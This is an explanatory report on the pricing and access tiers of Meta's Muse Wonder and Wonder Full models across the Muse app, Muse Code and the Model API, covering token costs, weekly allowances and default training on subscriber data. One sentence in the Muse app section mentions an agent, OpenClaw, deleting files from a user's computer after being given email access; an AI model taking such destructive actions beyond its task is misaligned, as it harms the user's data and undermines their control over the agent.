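# Pricing and access tiers for Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full

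## Meta's Muse models and the products that carry them

Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full are AI models that Meta released on 12 October 2026. Meta built them mainly to run agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through many steps, such as opening web pages, editing files or filling in forms. Customers can use Meta's models through a consumer app called Muse, a programming tool called Muse Code, and an interface for developers called the Meta Model API. Prices and the choice of model differ among the three.

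### The October release and the Muse family

Meta's announcement, *Muse Wonder* (2026), calls Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full the company's most capable models so far. Developers could use Wonder from the first day through the Model API and Muse Code, while Wonder Full was available only to Muse Code subscribers. Meta gave no date for the Muse app, but said Wonder would "soon" power parts of it, with paying subscribers getting it first. Wonder's codename during development was Watermelon, according to Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited in 金融界's Chinese financial news item *Meta推出付费AI模型Muse Wonder 订阅每月20或100美元* (2026).

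Muse is also the name of the whole model family, which began with Muse Spark. A team under Wang built Spark over nine months under the codename Avocado, and Meta released it on 8 April 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). Numbered updates followed over the summer. Version 1.3 came out on 2 September with what Meta described as large gains in programming and agent work, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Spark 1.3 remains on sale alongside Wonder as the cheaper choice, and Wonder Full is the top model in the range. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, scored Full a few points above Wonder at launch.

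Meta says Wonder and Wonder Full are built on larger and stronger base models than Spark 1.3. A base model is a general model trained on a large amount of data, which developers then train further on the kinds of task it will perform. Meta plotted scores on tasks it had targeted in this further training against scores on tasks it had not. In this test, which Meta ran on its own models, Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend for Spark 1.3 would predict. Size affects price because a larger model generally takes more computing to run, but how much more is unclear because Meta has not published the size of either Wonder model.

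The Muse family also includes Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta released in August 2026 for customers to run on their own machines. Meta released Muse Spark Open, a downloadable version of Spark, in October and added Muse Ember, a low-cost model, in November. It also sells Muse models for images, video and speech transcription, which are priced separately.

### From Llama to closed models

For years Meta published the weights of its main language models, called Llama. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and publishing them let anyone with suitable hardware run and adapt the models. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts critics' allegations that benchmark answers had contaminated the training data of Llama 4, the last major release in that line. In June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, a data company,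 and brought in its co-founder Wang to lead its AI work, which he reorganised into Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2026) dates Meta's turn away from open models to the Scale AI deal. Meta did not publish the weights of Muse Spark, the new organisation's first model, which worried developers who had built their projects on Llama.

Meta still publishes the weights of some models. It released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, and three days after Wonder it released a much larger model, Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. The licence carries some commercial limits, though Meta expects many developers to use the model free. Spark Open is version 1.2 of Spark, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*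 (2026) indicates, so Meta released the weights of the version before the one it was selling. It released no weights from the Wonder line. Wang explained in Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of security and performance.

Meta controls the price of Wonder because the model's weights are closed. Other companies can host Spark Open on their own computers and set their own price for it, but they can only pass Wonder requests on to Meta. This difference was hard to see in the prices charged in the autumn of 2026. *Muse Models by AI at Meta*, LLM Reference's catalogue of models and prices, lists the rates on 10 November. The resellers OpenRouter and Vercel charged the same as Meta for Wonder, and two independent hosts of Spark Open, Together AI and Fireworks AI, charged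 the same for it as Meta did for Spark 1.3.

### Three products with similar names

The **Muse app** is a personal agent for consumers. According to Keverenge's *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026), users can give it a task, and it can work across other apps, draw on personal information and keep working in the background. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026, for phones and the web. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that each agent has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer inside Meta's data centres, with a browser that the user can watch. The app has a free tier and plans at $20 and $100 a month. It is separate from the Meta AI app, the company's general assistant, which also runs on a Muse model.

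**Muse Code** is for programmers and runs in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. Meta describes it as a system in which several agents coordinate on every task, and sells it by monthly subscription. The Power and Maximum plans include Wonder Full.

The **Meta Model API** lets developers build Meta's models into their own products, such as customer service tools or programs that sort invoices. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of rules by which one program calls on another. This one accepts requests in the formats used by OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta's larger rivals in this business, so Meta can offer it as a drop-in replacement in software already written for their models. Developers pay by the amount of text processed.

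A subscription to one of these products may not cover another. The Rundown's *Muse Wonder* (2026), a user's guide from a training company, warns of this for the Muse app and Muse Code. Someone who pays $100 a month for the higher Muse app plan has no reason to expect access to Wonder Full, which Meta offers only through Muse Code, starting at $50 a month. Meta also bills its two developer products, Muse Code and the Model API, separately. A Muse Code subscription comes with its own credential, a digital key that identifies the customer, and covers only work done with that key. If the developer creates other keys for the Model API, Meta charges extra for their use.

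Some of the launch coverage blurred these distinctions. MediaPost's *Meta Launches AI Model To Power Digital Assistants* (2026), citing CNBC, reported on 13 October that Muse users would need a monthly subscription of $20 to $100 to use Wonder. The figures are correct, but they are the app prices Meta set in September, before Wonder existed as a product. Anyone who subscribed because of that report would have bought the Muse app before Wonder was available in it. Meta's press release, which WebWire carried as *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, still described the app rollout as upcoming on 15 October.

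### Tokens, allowances and the cost of agents

AI companies measure use in tokens, which are small units of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. They quote prices per million tokens and count what the customer sends (input) separately from what the model writes (output). Output costs more than input, five times as much for Wonder. One technical reason is that a model can process input tokens together but has to produce output tokens one at a time.

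Meta has a separate rate for cached input, which is input that the provider has already processed and bills at a lower rate when the customer sends it again. According to *Prompt caching*, documentation from the French competitor Mistral AI, if a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the stored computation for that text and process only the rest. Mistral charges a tenth of its normal input price for the reused part, but doesn't guarantee reuse every time.

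Customers on a monthly plan rarely see these numbers. They buy a usage allowance, which is the amount of use their subscription covers before they must wait, upgrade or pay by the token.

Agents are the reason that allowances run out. A chatbot reads a question once and writes a reply. An agent works in a loop: the model reads the task and chooses an action, other software carries the action out, the result joins the record of the work so far, and the model reads the whole record again before choosing its next action. If the record starts at *s* tokens and grows by *a* tokens with each step, then over *n* steps the model reads

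*ns* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens.

In an invented example, an agent's task starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and documents and adds 2,000 at each step. Over 20 steps the model reads 480,000 tokens, while a chatbot answering one question from the same starting material reads 5,000. Over 40 steps the total is 1.76 million, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the input cost. Real agents often shorten their records to save money, but this pattern of growth is general. The cached rate strongly affects an agent's bill because most of the input is repeated. In the 20-step case, only 43,000 of the 480,000 tokens are new. If the provider charged a tenth of the price for the rest, the input cost would fall by about 82%.

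Reasoning and agents add other costs. Models that reason before they act generate text that the customer may never read, and providers generally bill it as output. The Muse app's agents each need a virtual machine as well as a model, and Muse Code runs several agents at once. Wang told CNBC that Meta had trained Wonder to try other approaches to a problem "instead of stalling" and going back to the user, a behavior Meta markets as Active Focus. The extra steps may help an agent finish more tasks, but it may also use a lot of computing on a task it never finishes, which would use up the customer's allowance or raise the customer's bill.

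### Why some prices are flat and others metered

A person who asks the Muse app to find a restaurant table cannot know whether the job will take 10 steps or 100, and few consumers would accept a price they learn only afterwards. A flat fee shifts that uncertainty to the provider, which can bear it more easily because light users offset heavy ones across a large number of subscribers. But a flat fee appeals most to people who intend to use the product heavily, so the allowance limits what any one of them can cost. Wang made a similar case to Axios when the app came out. He expected the free tier to be enough for the vast majority of users, and said the paid plans help Meta cover the computing costs of "real power users".

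The same approach would work badly for the Model API. One key might serve a single hobbyist or a product with a million customers, and no monthly fee could suit both. A metered price grows with the developer's business, and developers can work out in advance what each customer will cost them by counting the tokens in a typical request. Muse Code lies between the two cases. Its users are individuals who want a predictable bill, but they are also programmers who may leave agents running for hours, so Meta offers both monthly plans and payment by the token.

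According to its developer documentation, *Models*, Meta also offers a heavily discounted Contributor tier in exchange for permission to train on what customers send and receive. It does not train on this data under the Standard tier.

### Plans and prices

Prices in the table are in US dollars. The Muse Code figures cover the two plans that include Wonder Full and come from *Meta Launches Muse Wonder &amp; Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* (Kanchwala, 2026), which reported them the day after the release. The token prices come from LLM Reference.

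| Route | Plan | Price | Models included | Date checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse app | Free tier and two paid plans | $0; $20 or $100 a month | Muse Wonder: announced, subscribers first | 13 October 2026 (free tier: 8 September 2026) |
| Muse Code | Power | $50 a month | Muse Wonder Full, Muse Wonder, Muse Spark 1.3 | 13 October 2026 |
| Muse Code | Maximum | $200 a month | Muse Wonder Full, Muse Wonder, Muse Spark 1.3 | 13 October 2026 |
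| Meta Model API | By the token | $4 input, $20 output per million tokens | Muse Wonder | 10 November 2026 |
| Meta Model API | By the token, Standard | $1.25 input, $4.25 output per million tokens | Muse Spark 1.3 | 10 November 2026 |
| Meta Model API | By the token, Contributor | $0.10 input, $0.20 output per million tokens | Muse Spark 1.3 | 10 November 2026 |
| Meta Model API | By the token | $0.10 input, $0.50 output per million tokens | Muse Ember | 10 November 2026 |

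## The Muse app: a free tier and plans at $20 and $100 a month

Free and paying users of the Muse app get the same kind of agent. The $20 and $100 plans let the agent do more work each week. Meta has also promised subscribers first access to Wonder for some of that work, but at launch the app ran on Muse Spark.

### An agent with its own computer

Each agent's virtual machine also holds the user's data and the credentials for any service they connect, according to Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse* (2026). Besides its browser, the agent has a file system and a terminal, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. It can make documents, web pages and small interactive tools, such as a spending tracker. Users give it instructions in a message thread in the Muse app or WhatsApp.

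Meta's examples of what the agent can do include selling a car for more money, lowering a bill and adjusting a training plan as the user's life changes. Jobs like these can take days or weeks, and the agent may return to them many times. It can also act on things the user mentioned only once, or suggest work unprompted, such as turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list.

A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine and controls Muse's internet access. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Users can let Muse read their email but not send any, or limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a set period. Executives told Axios that people who must approve every small step may start approving without thinking. Muse therefore asks for approval before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or buying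 something, and goes ahead with low-risk ones that the user has already authorised. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, has written publicly about a different agent, OpenClaw, which deleted files from her computer after she gave it access to her email.

The subscription price does not include what the agent buys. Muse can check out through Link, Stripe's payment service, which creates a single-use card number so the shop never receives the customer's real card details. Link's purchase protections, including cover for damaged or lost items, are free on eligible purchases.

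Some businesses don't want to deal with agents. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios. A larger plan allows more attempts at a task, but other companies can still refuse the agent.

Meta may use people's interactions with Muse to train its models by default. Users can opt out, and the launch post lists no charge for doing so. Developers using the Model API, by contrast, pay much less for Spark 1.3 if they allow training. The app carries no advertising, and Meta says it does not share conversations or data from the virtual machine with its advertising systems. The company planned to add a confidential version before the end of 2026, in which only the user would hold the key to the encrypted machine and Meta could not see inside. The launch post gives no price for that version.

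### What each tier allows

Meta's launch post says Muse is "free for most of what people need" and mentions subscriptions for people who want to do more, but gives no plan names, prices or limits. TechRepublic reports that the $20 plan is called Power and the $100 plan is called Maximum. The two Muse Code plans with Wonder Full have the same names.

The free tier allows 100 million tokens a week, according to a Threads post by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited in Gizmodo's *Meta’s Muse Let Me Waste a Mind-Boggling Amount of Free Compute*. Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* (2026) gives weekly limits of 500 million tokens for the paid Power plan and 3 billion for Maximum (“Max”), but says nobody had independently confirmed them. If they are right, Power allows five times as many tokens as the free tier, and Maximum allows six times as many as Power for five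 times the price, so the bulk discount is small.

Few customers will know how much work 100 million tokens covers. The agent in the earlier example, which starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step, reads 480,000 tokens in a 20-step task and 40.8 million in a 200-step task. The table shows how many such tasks would fit into each weekly allowance, considering only input and assuming that the app counts repeated input in full.

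| Tier | US price per month | Reported weekly allowance | 20-step tasks per week | 200-step tasks per week | Allowance checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 100 million tokens | 208 | 2 | Autumn 2026 |
| Power | $20 | 500 million tokens (unconfirmed) | 1,041 | 12 | 10 November 2026 |
| Maximum | $100 | 3 billion tokens (unconfirmed) | 6,250 | 73 | 10 November 2026 |

On these assumptions, a free user could hand over nearly 30 short errands a day. Two long projects would use up most of the same allowance. A real agent would probably use less on the long projects, because developers usually have it summarise or drop old parts of its record. These estimates also depend heavily on how Meta counts repeated input. If it counted only new tokens, a free user could run more than 2,000 of the 20-step tasks a week.

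Background work could use up an allowance without the user noticing. Suppose the agent checks a booking page every hour for a cancellation, and each check takes ten steps. The agent would read 140,000 tokens per check and about 23.5 million in a week, nearly a quarter of the free allowance. The user may see only a message that no table is available.

An in-app meter warns users before further use requires payment, according to the technology site tbreak. This makes an unexpected charge less likely, though it doesn't tell people in advance how much of their allowance a task will use. Because the limit is weekly, someone who plans a wedding in one week and barely opens the app for the next three could hit it, even if their monthly total is well below four weeks' allowance.

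### Who pays for the computing

The reported limits fit Wang's expectation that most people can manage on the free tier. Someone who gives the agent a few errands a day would use far fewer than 100 million tokens, unless the agent did a lot of work in the background.

Meta's cost of running the app is not public, so it is harder to judge how far the paid plans help cover the computing costs of heavy users. Its prices for developers give a rough comparison. A Power subscriber who used the full reported allowance would use about 2.2 billion tokens in an average month. A developer would pay about $217 for that many tokens at the Contributor tier's rate for Spark 1.3 input on 10 November ($0.10 per million), or about $2,700 at the Standard rate ($1.25 per million). For a Maximum subscriber, the equivalent figures are $1,300 and $16,250.

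Meta's actual cost of serving such a subscriber may differ from these sums, because the developer price may include a profit, or Meta may set it low to win customers or collect training data. Much of an agent's input is also repeated text, which is cheaper to process. Still, $20 is less than a tenth of even the lower figure, so a customer who used a whole Power allowance seems unlikely to cover the cost of their use. If so, the plans depend on most subscribers using far less than they are allowed. Wang's remark is consistent with this, since he said only that the subscriptions help with the costs.

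The free tier relies even more on light use. Zuckerberg told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). If all of them used their full free allowance, Muse would process a quadrillion tokens a week. That much text would cost developers $100 million a week even at the Contributor rate for input. Actual use must be far lower, because many people open an account to try a product and seldom return.

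Meta may have reasons for its generous free tier that Wang did not mention. Gizmodo's reporter mentioned the allowance alongside July news that Meta was looking to sell cloud computing to other companies, which critics at the time took as a sign that it had built too many data centres. If some of its machines would otherwise stand idle, a free user costs Meta little beyond electricity. A large free tier also lets people get used to handing work to an agent before they have to decide whether to pay for it. Both explanations are compatible with Wang's, but they suggest that Meta could lower the free limit if its machines fill up or once users have formed the habit.

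Cheaper computing would push the other way. Zuckerberg said on the October earnings call that he planned to increase Muse's computing efficiency tenfold within a year, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Meta could then do ten times as much work on the same machines. It could pass the saving on through larger allowances or lower prices, keep it as profit, or spend it on running a larger model such as Wonder.

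### When Wonder reaches the app

Like MediaPost, two other outlets linked Wonder to the app's paid plans on 13 October. The news agency dpa-AFX ran the headline *Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Model With Paid Plans* (2026). 金融界 reported that Wonder was not free and that Muse app users could choose a plan at $20 or $100 a month. Meta's statement that the app would get Wonder later is more reliable than these reports, since the company controls the release.

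As of 5 December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether Wonder has reached subscribers, or when. On 10 November, Free Press Journal said the paid tiers add higher usage caps and did not mention Wonder. The omission is weak evidence of a delay, because the article was about prices in India, not models. Anyone subscribing only for Wonder may want to check which model the app offers before paying.

It is also unclear whether the two plans will get the same access. Meta promised Wonder to "subscribers" without distinguishing Power from Maximum, so nothing in the announcement suggests that the extra $80 a month buys earlier access or a better model. Meta also did not say how Wonder would count against the weekly allowance. Under the Model API's Standard tier, Wonder costs 3.2 times as much as Spark 1.3 for input and 4.7 times as much for output. If the app counts every token equally, subscribers will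 get the more expensive model at no extra charge and Meta will cover the difference. If it weights Wonder's tokens by input price, Power's reported 500 million tokens would shrink to about 156 million for anyone who used only Wonder.

Meta may not intend subscribers to use Wonder all the time. In its newsroom post, which WebWire carried, Meta says Wonder will power "more of" Muse. In its research announcement, it says it plans to use Wonder to generate artifacts, the documents and small tools that Muse makes for its users, and to handle "processes that require more intelligence". This suggests that the app will send hard jobs to Wonder and simple ones to a cheaper model. That would save computing, but subscribers might not know which model had handled a given request.

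According to 金融界, Wang said Meta had developed Wonder to avoid mistakes in jobs such as booking restaurants and checking for vacancies. A more reliable model could complete more tasks within an allowance, even if each token counted for more, because it would use fewer tokens on repeated attempts.

Meta has offered free users future models developed with Wonder's help, but not Wonder itself. It said it would use Wonder "in the future" to develop specialised models that it could bring to everyone using Muse. It gave no date and did not say what the models would specialise in or how Wonder would help to develop them. One common method is to train a smaller model on examples of good work produced by a large one. The smaller model can come close to the large one on a narrow range of tasks and costs much less to run, which would suit a free service with millions of users.

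### Prices and availability outside the United States

Meta opened the app in Canada on 18 September, ten days after the US launch. Muse was also available in Japan and Singapore by 10 November, according to Free Press Journal. Users have to be at least 18 and in a supported country.

Meta may launch the paid plans in India next. Free Press Journal, citing The Hindu, reports prices of ₹1,799 a month for Power and ₹8,999 for Maximum. By 10 November, Meta had confirmed neither the prices nor a launch date, and people in India who tried to sign up were put on a waiting list. Free Press Journal also cites an earlier conversion of the US prices to roughly ₹1,900 and ₹9,500, so the Indian plans would cost about 5% less than the American ones. A difference that small could come from rounding or a change in the exchange rate, and would not amount to a price adjusted for India's much lower incomes.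 At these prices, most Indian users would probably have even more reason than Americans to stay on the free tier.

Customers who subscribe through Apple's App Store or Google Play might pay slightly more than the reported rupee prices, probably because Apple and Google charge a commission on those sales.

Some people in India have already used Muse by signing up through a VPN, which can make a connection appear to come from another country. The Hindu reportedly found that some kept their access after turning the VPN off. Meta's terms require users to be physically in a country where Muse operates, and Meta may suspend the Meta account linked to the app if they break this rule.

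Free Press Journal cites reports that Muse may soon replace Meta AI in WhatsApp. India is a key market for WhatsApp, so if Meta made the change there with the same free allowance, it could gain a very large number of users who cost money to serve and have little reason to subscribe.

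## Muse Code: four plans, two of which include Wonder Full

Muse Code plans with Wonder reportedly start at $5 a month, a tenth of the price of the cheapest plan with Wonder Full. Meta can train its models on subscribers' work unless they change a setting.

### From paying by the token to monthly plans

Meta released Muse Code as a beta for macOS and Linux on 5 August 2026. It was the company's first major push into programming agents, according to MacRumors' *Meta's New Mac Coding Agent Costs Up to 20x Less* (2026), and it competes with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A programmer installs the tool with one command and starts it in the project's folder. The agent can then plan a change, edit the files and check the result.

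Muse Code first ran on Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had trained more heavily on programming than the previous version. In *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, Willison (2026) quotes Meta as saying it "co-trained" the model with Muse Code so that the model would perform best there. Willison took the release as more evidence that a model's most important skill is now using tools over a long series of steps. Training for that skill takes many records of such work, and a programming agent produces them whenever someone uses it, so Meta has a reason to want its customers' session data as well as their subscription fees.

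In August, Meta offered no subscription. In *Meta Muse Code pricing*, Nugraha (2026) searched Meta's product page for nine words, including "free", "plan", "limit" and "cap", and found none of them. The page listed only token prices for Spark. Composio's *Muse Code vs Claude Code* considered this a disadvantage of Meta's tool, because Claude Code came with a monthly plan, which made its bill more predictable.

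The monthly plans followed on 31 August, when Meta announced them on its developer site under the heading "New plans and features" and said that Muse Code was out of beta. Meta added Spark 1.3 to Muse Code two days later, and Wonder and Wonder Full on 12 October. By then Muse Code also ran on Windows, according to Le Fil IA's *Meta lance Muse Wonder et Muse Wonder Full* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article on the technology site MarkTechPost. Programmers can still pay by the token by running Muse Code with a Model API key.

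### What the four plans cost

The fullest list of prices comes from Le Recul, a French site that checks AI companies' claims. Its article *Muse Wonder : Meta affirme avoir rattrapé OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) lists Meta's Muse Code page as a source. The allowances come from Amplifying's *Muse Code* (2026), an entry in a directory of programming agents. Meta defines the three larger plans as multiples of the smallest, so the table also gives the price per unit of Everyday use. The prices are as of 16 October 2026 and the allowances as of 12 October.

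| Plan | Price per month | Use compared with Everyday | Prompts per five hours | Price per unit of Everyday use | Wonder Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | $5 | 1× | 10–50 | $5.00 | No |
| High | $15 | 5× | 50–250 | $3.00 | No |
| Power | $50 | 20× | 200–1,000 | $2.50 | Yes |
| Maximum | $200 | 80× | 800–4,000 | $2.50 | Yes |

All four plans include Wonder, Spark and Muse Image, Meta's image model.

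Le Fil IA and Kanchwala also give $50 for Power and $200 for Maximum, but only Le Recul gives the $15 price for High. Amplifying lists no prices, but says Meta shows them during sign-up, along with the plans available in the customer's region. The Rundown says Meta offers Wonder Full on eligible Power and Maximum plans "where available", without naming the countries. Customers outside the United States may therefore see different prices or fewer plans.

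Maximum costs four times as much as Power for four times the allowance, and both plans include the same models. Someone unsure how much they will need can start with Power and move up if they run out, without paying a higher rate. High does have a lower rate than Everyday, since it costs three times as much for five times the allowance.

Meta does not appear to charge extra for Wonder Full. Moving from High to Power, the step that adds it, costs $35 for 15 more units, or $2.33 per unit. That is slightly less than the $2.50 per additional unit for moving from Everyday to High or from Power to Maximum.

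Customers pay for Wonder Full through the minimum purchase instead. A programmer who needs only five units a month, which the High plan would cover, has to buy 20 to use Wonder Full for the occasional hard problem. That raises the monthly bill from $15 to $50, and the price per unit used from $3 to $10. For someone who needs 20 units anyway, the stronger model costs nothing extra.

The Muse app's Power and Maximum plans are separate from the Muse Code plans of the same names. *First Impression of Muse*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, describes the app's upgrade offer, which listed the same weekly token limits that Free Press Journal had called unconfirmed. Customers can't compare these limits directly with Muse Code's, which are set in prompts rather than tokens.

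### How far an allowance goes

Everyday's range of 10 to 50 prompts is wide because some prompts require much more work than others. A customer might use one prompt to have the agent correct a spelling mistake and another to have it move a whole program to a new database. Amplifying notes that Meta publishes relative amounts of use and does not guarantee a number of tokens. Customers can therefore compare the plans more easily than they can judge which one meets their needs.

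The number of agents working on a prompt adds to the uncertainty. According to Verdent's *What is Muse Code* (2026), agents can each edit a separate copy of the project to avoid overwriting one another's files, while others stay active in the background for the whole session. Composio found that the tool could run 2 to 16 such agents, depending on the computer's number of processor cores. If eight agents each read a large part of a project, a single prompt could use about eight times as many tokens as it would with one agent. People who give Muse Code big jobs should probably plan on the lower end of each range.

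Even the lower end of Power's range is high for someone who works on one thing at a time. In Artificial Analysis tests cited in Le Recul's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 contre Muse Wonder Full* (2026), Wonder Full took an average of 29 minutes to finish a programming task in Muse Code. At that rate, someone running one task after another would finish about ten in five hours, while Power allows at least 200 prompts. Each task would have to use as much of the allowance as 20 ordinary large prompts before the limit became a problem. Power and Maximum look better suited to people who run many jobs at once or have software send prompts for them.

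The five-hour period makes the limit less severe than a weekly one. A subscriber who runs out in the morning can work again in the afternoon, whereas a Muse app user may have to wait days. As with the app's limit, unused allowance doesn't carry over, so somebody who programs only on Saturdays gets no credit for the other six days.

A programmer who used up the allowance for two periods on each of 21 working days would send between 420 and 2,100 prompts a month on the Everyday plan. The $5 fee would then work out to from 1.2 cents down to a quarter of a cent per prompt. Most people will pay more per prompt because few will use that much of their allowance.

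Subscribers who reach the limit can wait for the next period, move to a larger plan, or continue with a separately billed API key. Since the last option requires them to switch keys, they are unlikely to run up extra charges by accident.

It is unconfirmed whether Wonder Full uses up the allowance faster than Wonder. Amplifying gives one multiple for each plan and no separate rate for each model. If Meta counted a prompt to Wonder Full as two, a Power subscriber who used only Wonder Full would get 10 units for $50. That is $5 a unit, the same rate as Everyday, so buying the larger plan would bring no saving. It is also unconfirmed, in both Muse Code and the Muse app, whether Wonder uses up the allowance faster than Spark, so a $5 subscriber who chooses Wonder for every small job might run out sooner.

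Reports from the first days after launch are a poor guide to this question because, according to Le Recul, Muse Code was using up subscribers' quotas abnormally fast until Meta corrected the fault on 13 October. Anyone who tried Wonder Full on the first day could easily have blamed the model for a fault in the tool. A subscriber can now compare the two models by giving them the same task in separate periods and checking how much of the quota each one uses.

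### Wonder Full only by subscription

*Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Models With Improved Memory and Coding* (Levytam, 2026) reported on the day of the release that Meta gave API access only to Wonder, so Wonder Full has no token price. The $5 plan is a cheap way to try Wonder, but trying Wonder Full costs at least $50.

The restriction matters most to developers who build products. A company that makes accounting software can call Wonder from its own program and charge customers for the result. It cannot do this with Wonder Full, because a subscriber's credential works only inside Muse Code. Muse Code does have a headless mode, in which software can send prompts without a person typing at the terminal. The Rundown used this mode to test Wonder, and a programmer with a Power plan could presumably use it to have Wonder Full check their own new code overnight.

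Outside evidence about the stronger model is also scarcer. Le Recul reviewed nearly a thousand comments on the launches of Wonder and Anthropic's rival model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It found that most people who had published a test of "Muse Wonder" had used the standard model, and that several regretted it. One exception was Kingy.ai, a review site that paid for a subscription and gave Wonder Full small but real projects. Buyers deciding between High and Power therefore have few independent accounts to consult. The Rundown suggests comparing Wonder Full with a cheaper model on hard cases that the cheaper one gets wrong.

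Meta does not appear to have explained why it keeps Wonder Full out of the API. One possible reason, inferred from how the two products work, is a shortage of computing power. If Wonder Full is expensive to run, a subscription lets Meta limit how much each customer uses, while one large API customer could send thousands of requests a minute. A shortage would also explain why Meta requires a plan with a large allowance, since the higher price keeps the number of users down.

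Meta may also have restricted its best model to subscribers to collect training data. Le Recul points out that the only way to get the model is through a subscription that permits training by default, but doesn't claim that this was Meta's motive. The evidence for it is weak, because subscribers can refuse and a company mainly interested in data could have offered an API discount on Wonder to developers who shared theirs. Meta was doing this with Spark, but ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026) showed no such offer for Wonder on 13 October.

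### Contributor mode: from a discount to a default

Meta first asked developers for training data in return for a lower price. In August its API listed Spark 1.2 under two names. The name "muse-spark-1.2" selected the Standard tier, and "muse-spark-1.2-contributor" selected a discounted tier that lets Meta train on both prompts and the model's responses. Meta describes the tier as "a model attribute" that sets both the price and the use of data. Developers could therefore choose a tier for each request, for example by sending public code to the discounted tier and private code to the Standard tier.

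The offer continued with Spark 1.3, released on 2 September 2026. *Day 0 support*, a notice from LiteLLM, whose software connects programs to many AI providers, gives the terms as of that day and mentions no end date for the discount.

| Muse Spark 1.3, 2 September 2026 | Standard | Contributor | Standard price ÷ Contributor price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $1.25 | $0.10 | 12.5 |
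| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.15 | $0.002 | 75 |
| Output, per million tokens | $4.25 | $0.20 | 21.25 |
| Meta may train on the data | No | Yes | – |
| Requests per minute | 3,000 | 100 | – |

The saving on input is larger for agents than the headline rate suggests, because they mostly read repeated text. If Meta billed all the repeated text in the earlier 20-step example at the cached rate, the input would cost about 12 cents under Standard and half a cent under Contributor. That is a 23-fold difference, compared with 12.5-fold for entirely new input. Meta would give up about 11 cents of input charges, and some output charges, in return for the full record of a 20-step job.

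Meta limits how much data a customer can supply at this price. iGeeksBlog's *Meta launches Muse Code for Mac with cheaper pricing* gives the Contributor tier's limit in August as 60 requests a minute, and in September it was 100. According to LiteLLM, Meta applies the limit to a whole team, so a developer can't get round it by creating more keys. One programmer with a few agents would seldom reach 100 requests a minute, but a popular product would do so quickly, so the discount is most useful to individuals and small teams. Verdent reported in August that Meta also restricted the tier to certain countries and applied a rolling five-hour window to it.

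It was not entirely clear which tier new users started on in the Muse Code beta. Engadget's *Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent* relays Meta's statement that the tool used Spark's ordinary pay-as-you-go price by default, which would mean Standard. Nugraha found that Meta's documentation and its launch post were inconsistent on this.

Amplifying and The Rundown both say that Muse Code subscriptions start in Contributor mode, and The Rundown links to Meta's subscription documentation to support this. Subscribers therefore have to change a setting to prevent Meta from training on their data, while API developers have to choose the Contributor version of a model to allow it.

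The link between training and price also became harder to see. An API developer who accepts training gets a discount of more than 90%. A subscriber appears to pay the same $5 or $200 either way, since none of the published descriptions mentions a higher fee or a smaller allowance for people who turn the mode off. Meta may have set the plan prices low because it expects most subscribers to leave the mode on. In that case, subscribers who opt out get the low price without supplying the data. The prices may also have nothing to do with training, in which case subscribers who leave the mode on give Meta their data and get nothing in return.

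Contributor mode probably covers Wonder and Wonder Full when people use them through a subscription. Amplifying describes the default as applying to subscriptions in general, with no exception for any model. Le Recul, which read the subscription documentation and terms of use, says the plans with Wonder Full allow training by default. For API use, however, ModelIndex.ai listed discounted Contributor prices for Spark 1.3 and 1.2 on 13 October, but only a Standard price for Wonder. Developers who pay for Wonder by the token are therefore not offered the discount, and Meta does not train on their data.

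### Turning the mode off

Subscribers can disable Contributor mode. According to Nugraha, programmers could switch tiers during the August beta with a command inside the tool, but Meta may have moved the control when it introduced subscriptions. The Rundown advises customers to check the setting before they add any private work, and to use made-up material for a first test. The order matters because a programming agent started in a project's folder opens whatever files it needs on its own, and their contents become part of the prompt.

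A session can therefore contain much more than the programmer typed. iGeeksBlog advises caution with private projects, client work, unreleased products and API keys. API keys are easy to overlook because programmers often keep them, along with passwords, in small settings files beside their code, and an agent may read those files while looking for the cause of a bug.

According to Amplifying, turning the mode off keeps "future content" out of model training. That wording does not guarantee that Meta will delete the sessions it has already collected or leave them unused. If Meta has already trained a model on a session, deleting the stored copy would not remove what the model learned from it. Developers have no cheap and reliable way to remove one customer's contribution from a finished model, short of retraining it without that material.

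If a programmer subscribes on a Monday, works on a client's project for three days, and discovers the setting on Thursday, changing it covers only work from Thursday on. The code from the first three days may already be in Meta's training data, and the programmer may have unknowingly broken a promise of confidentiality to the client.

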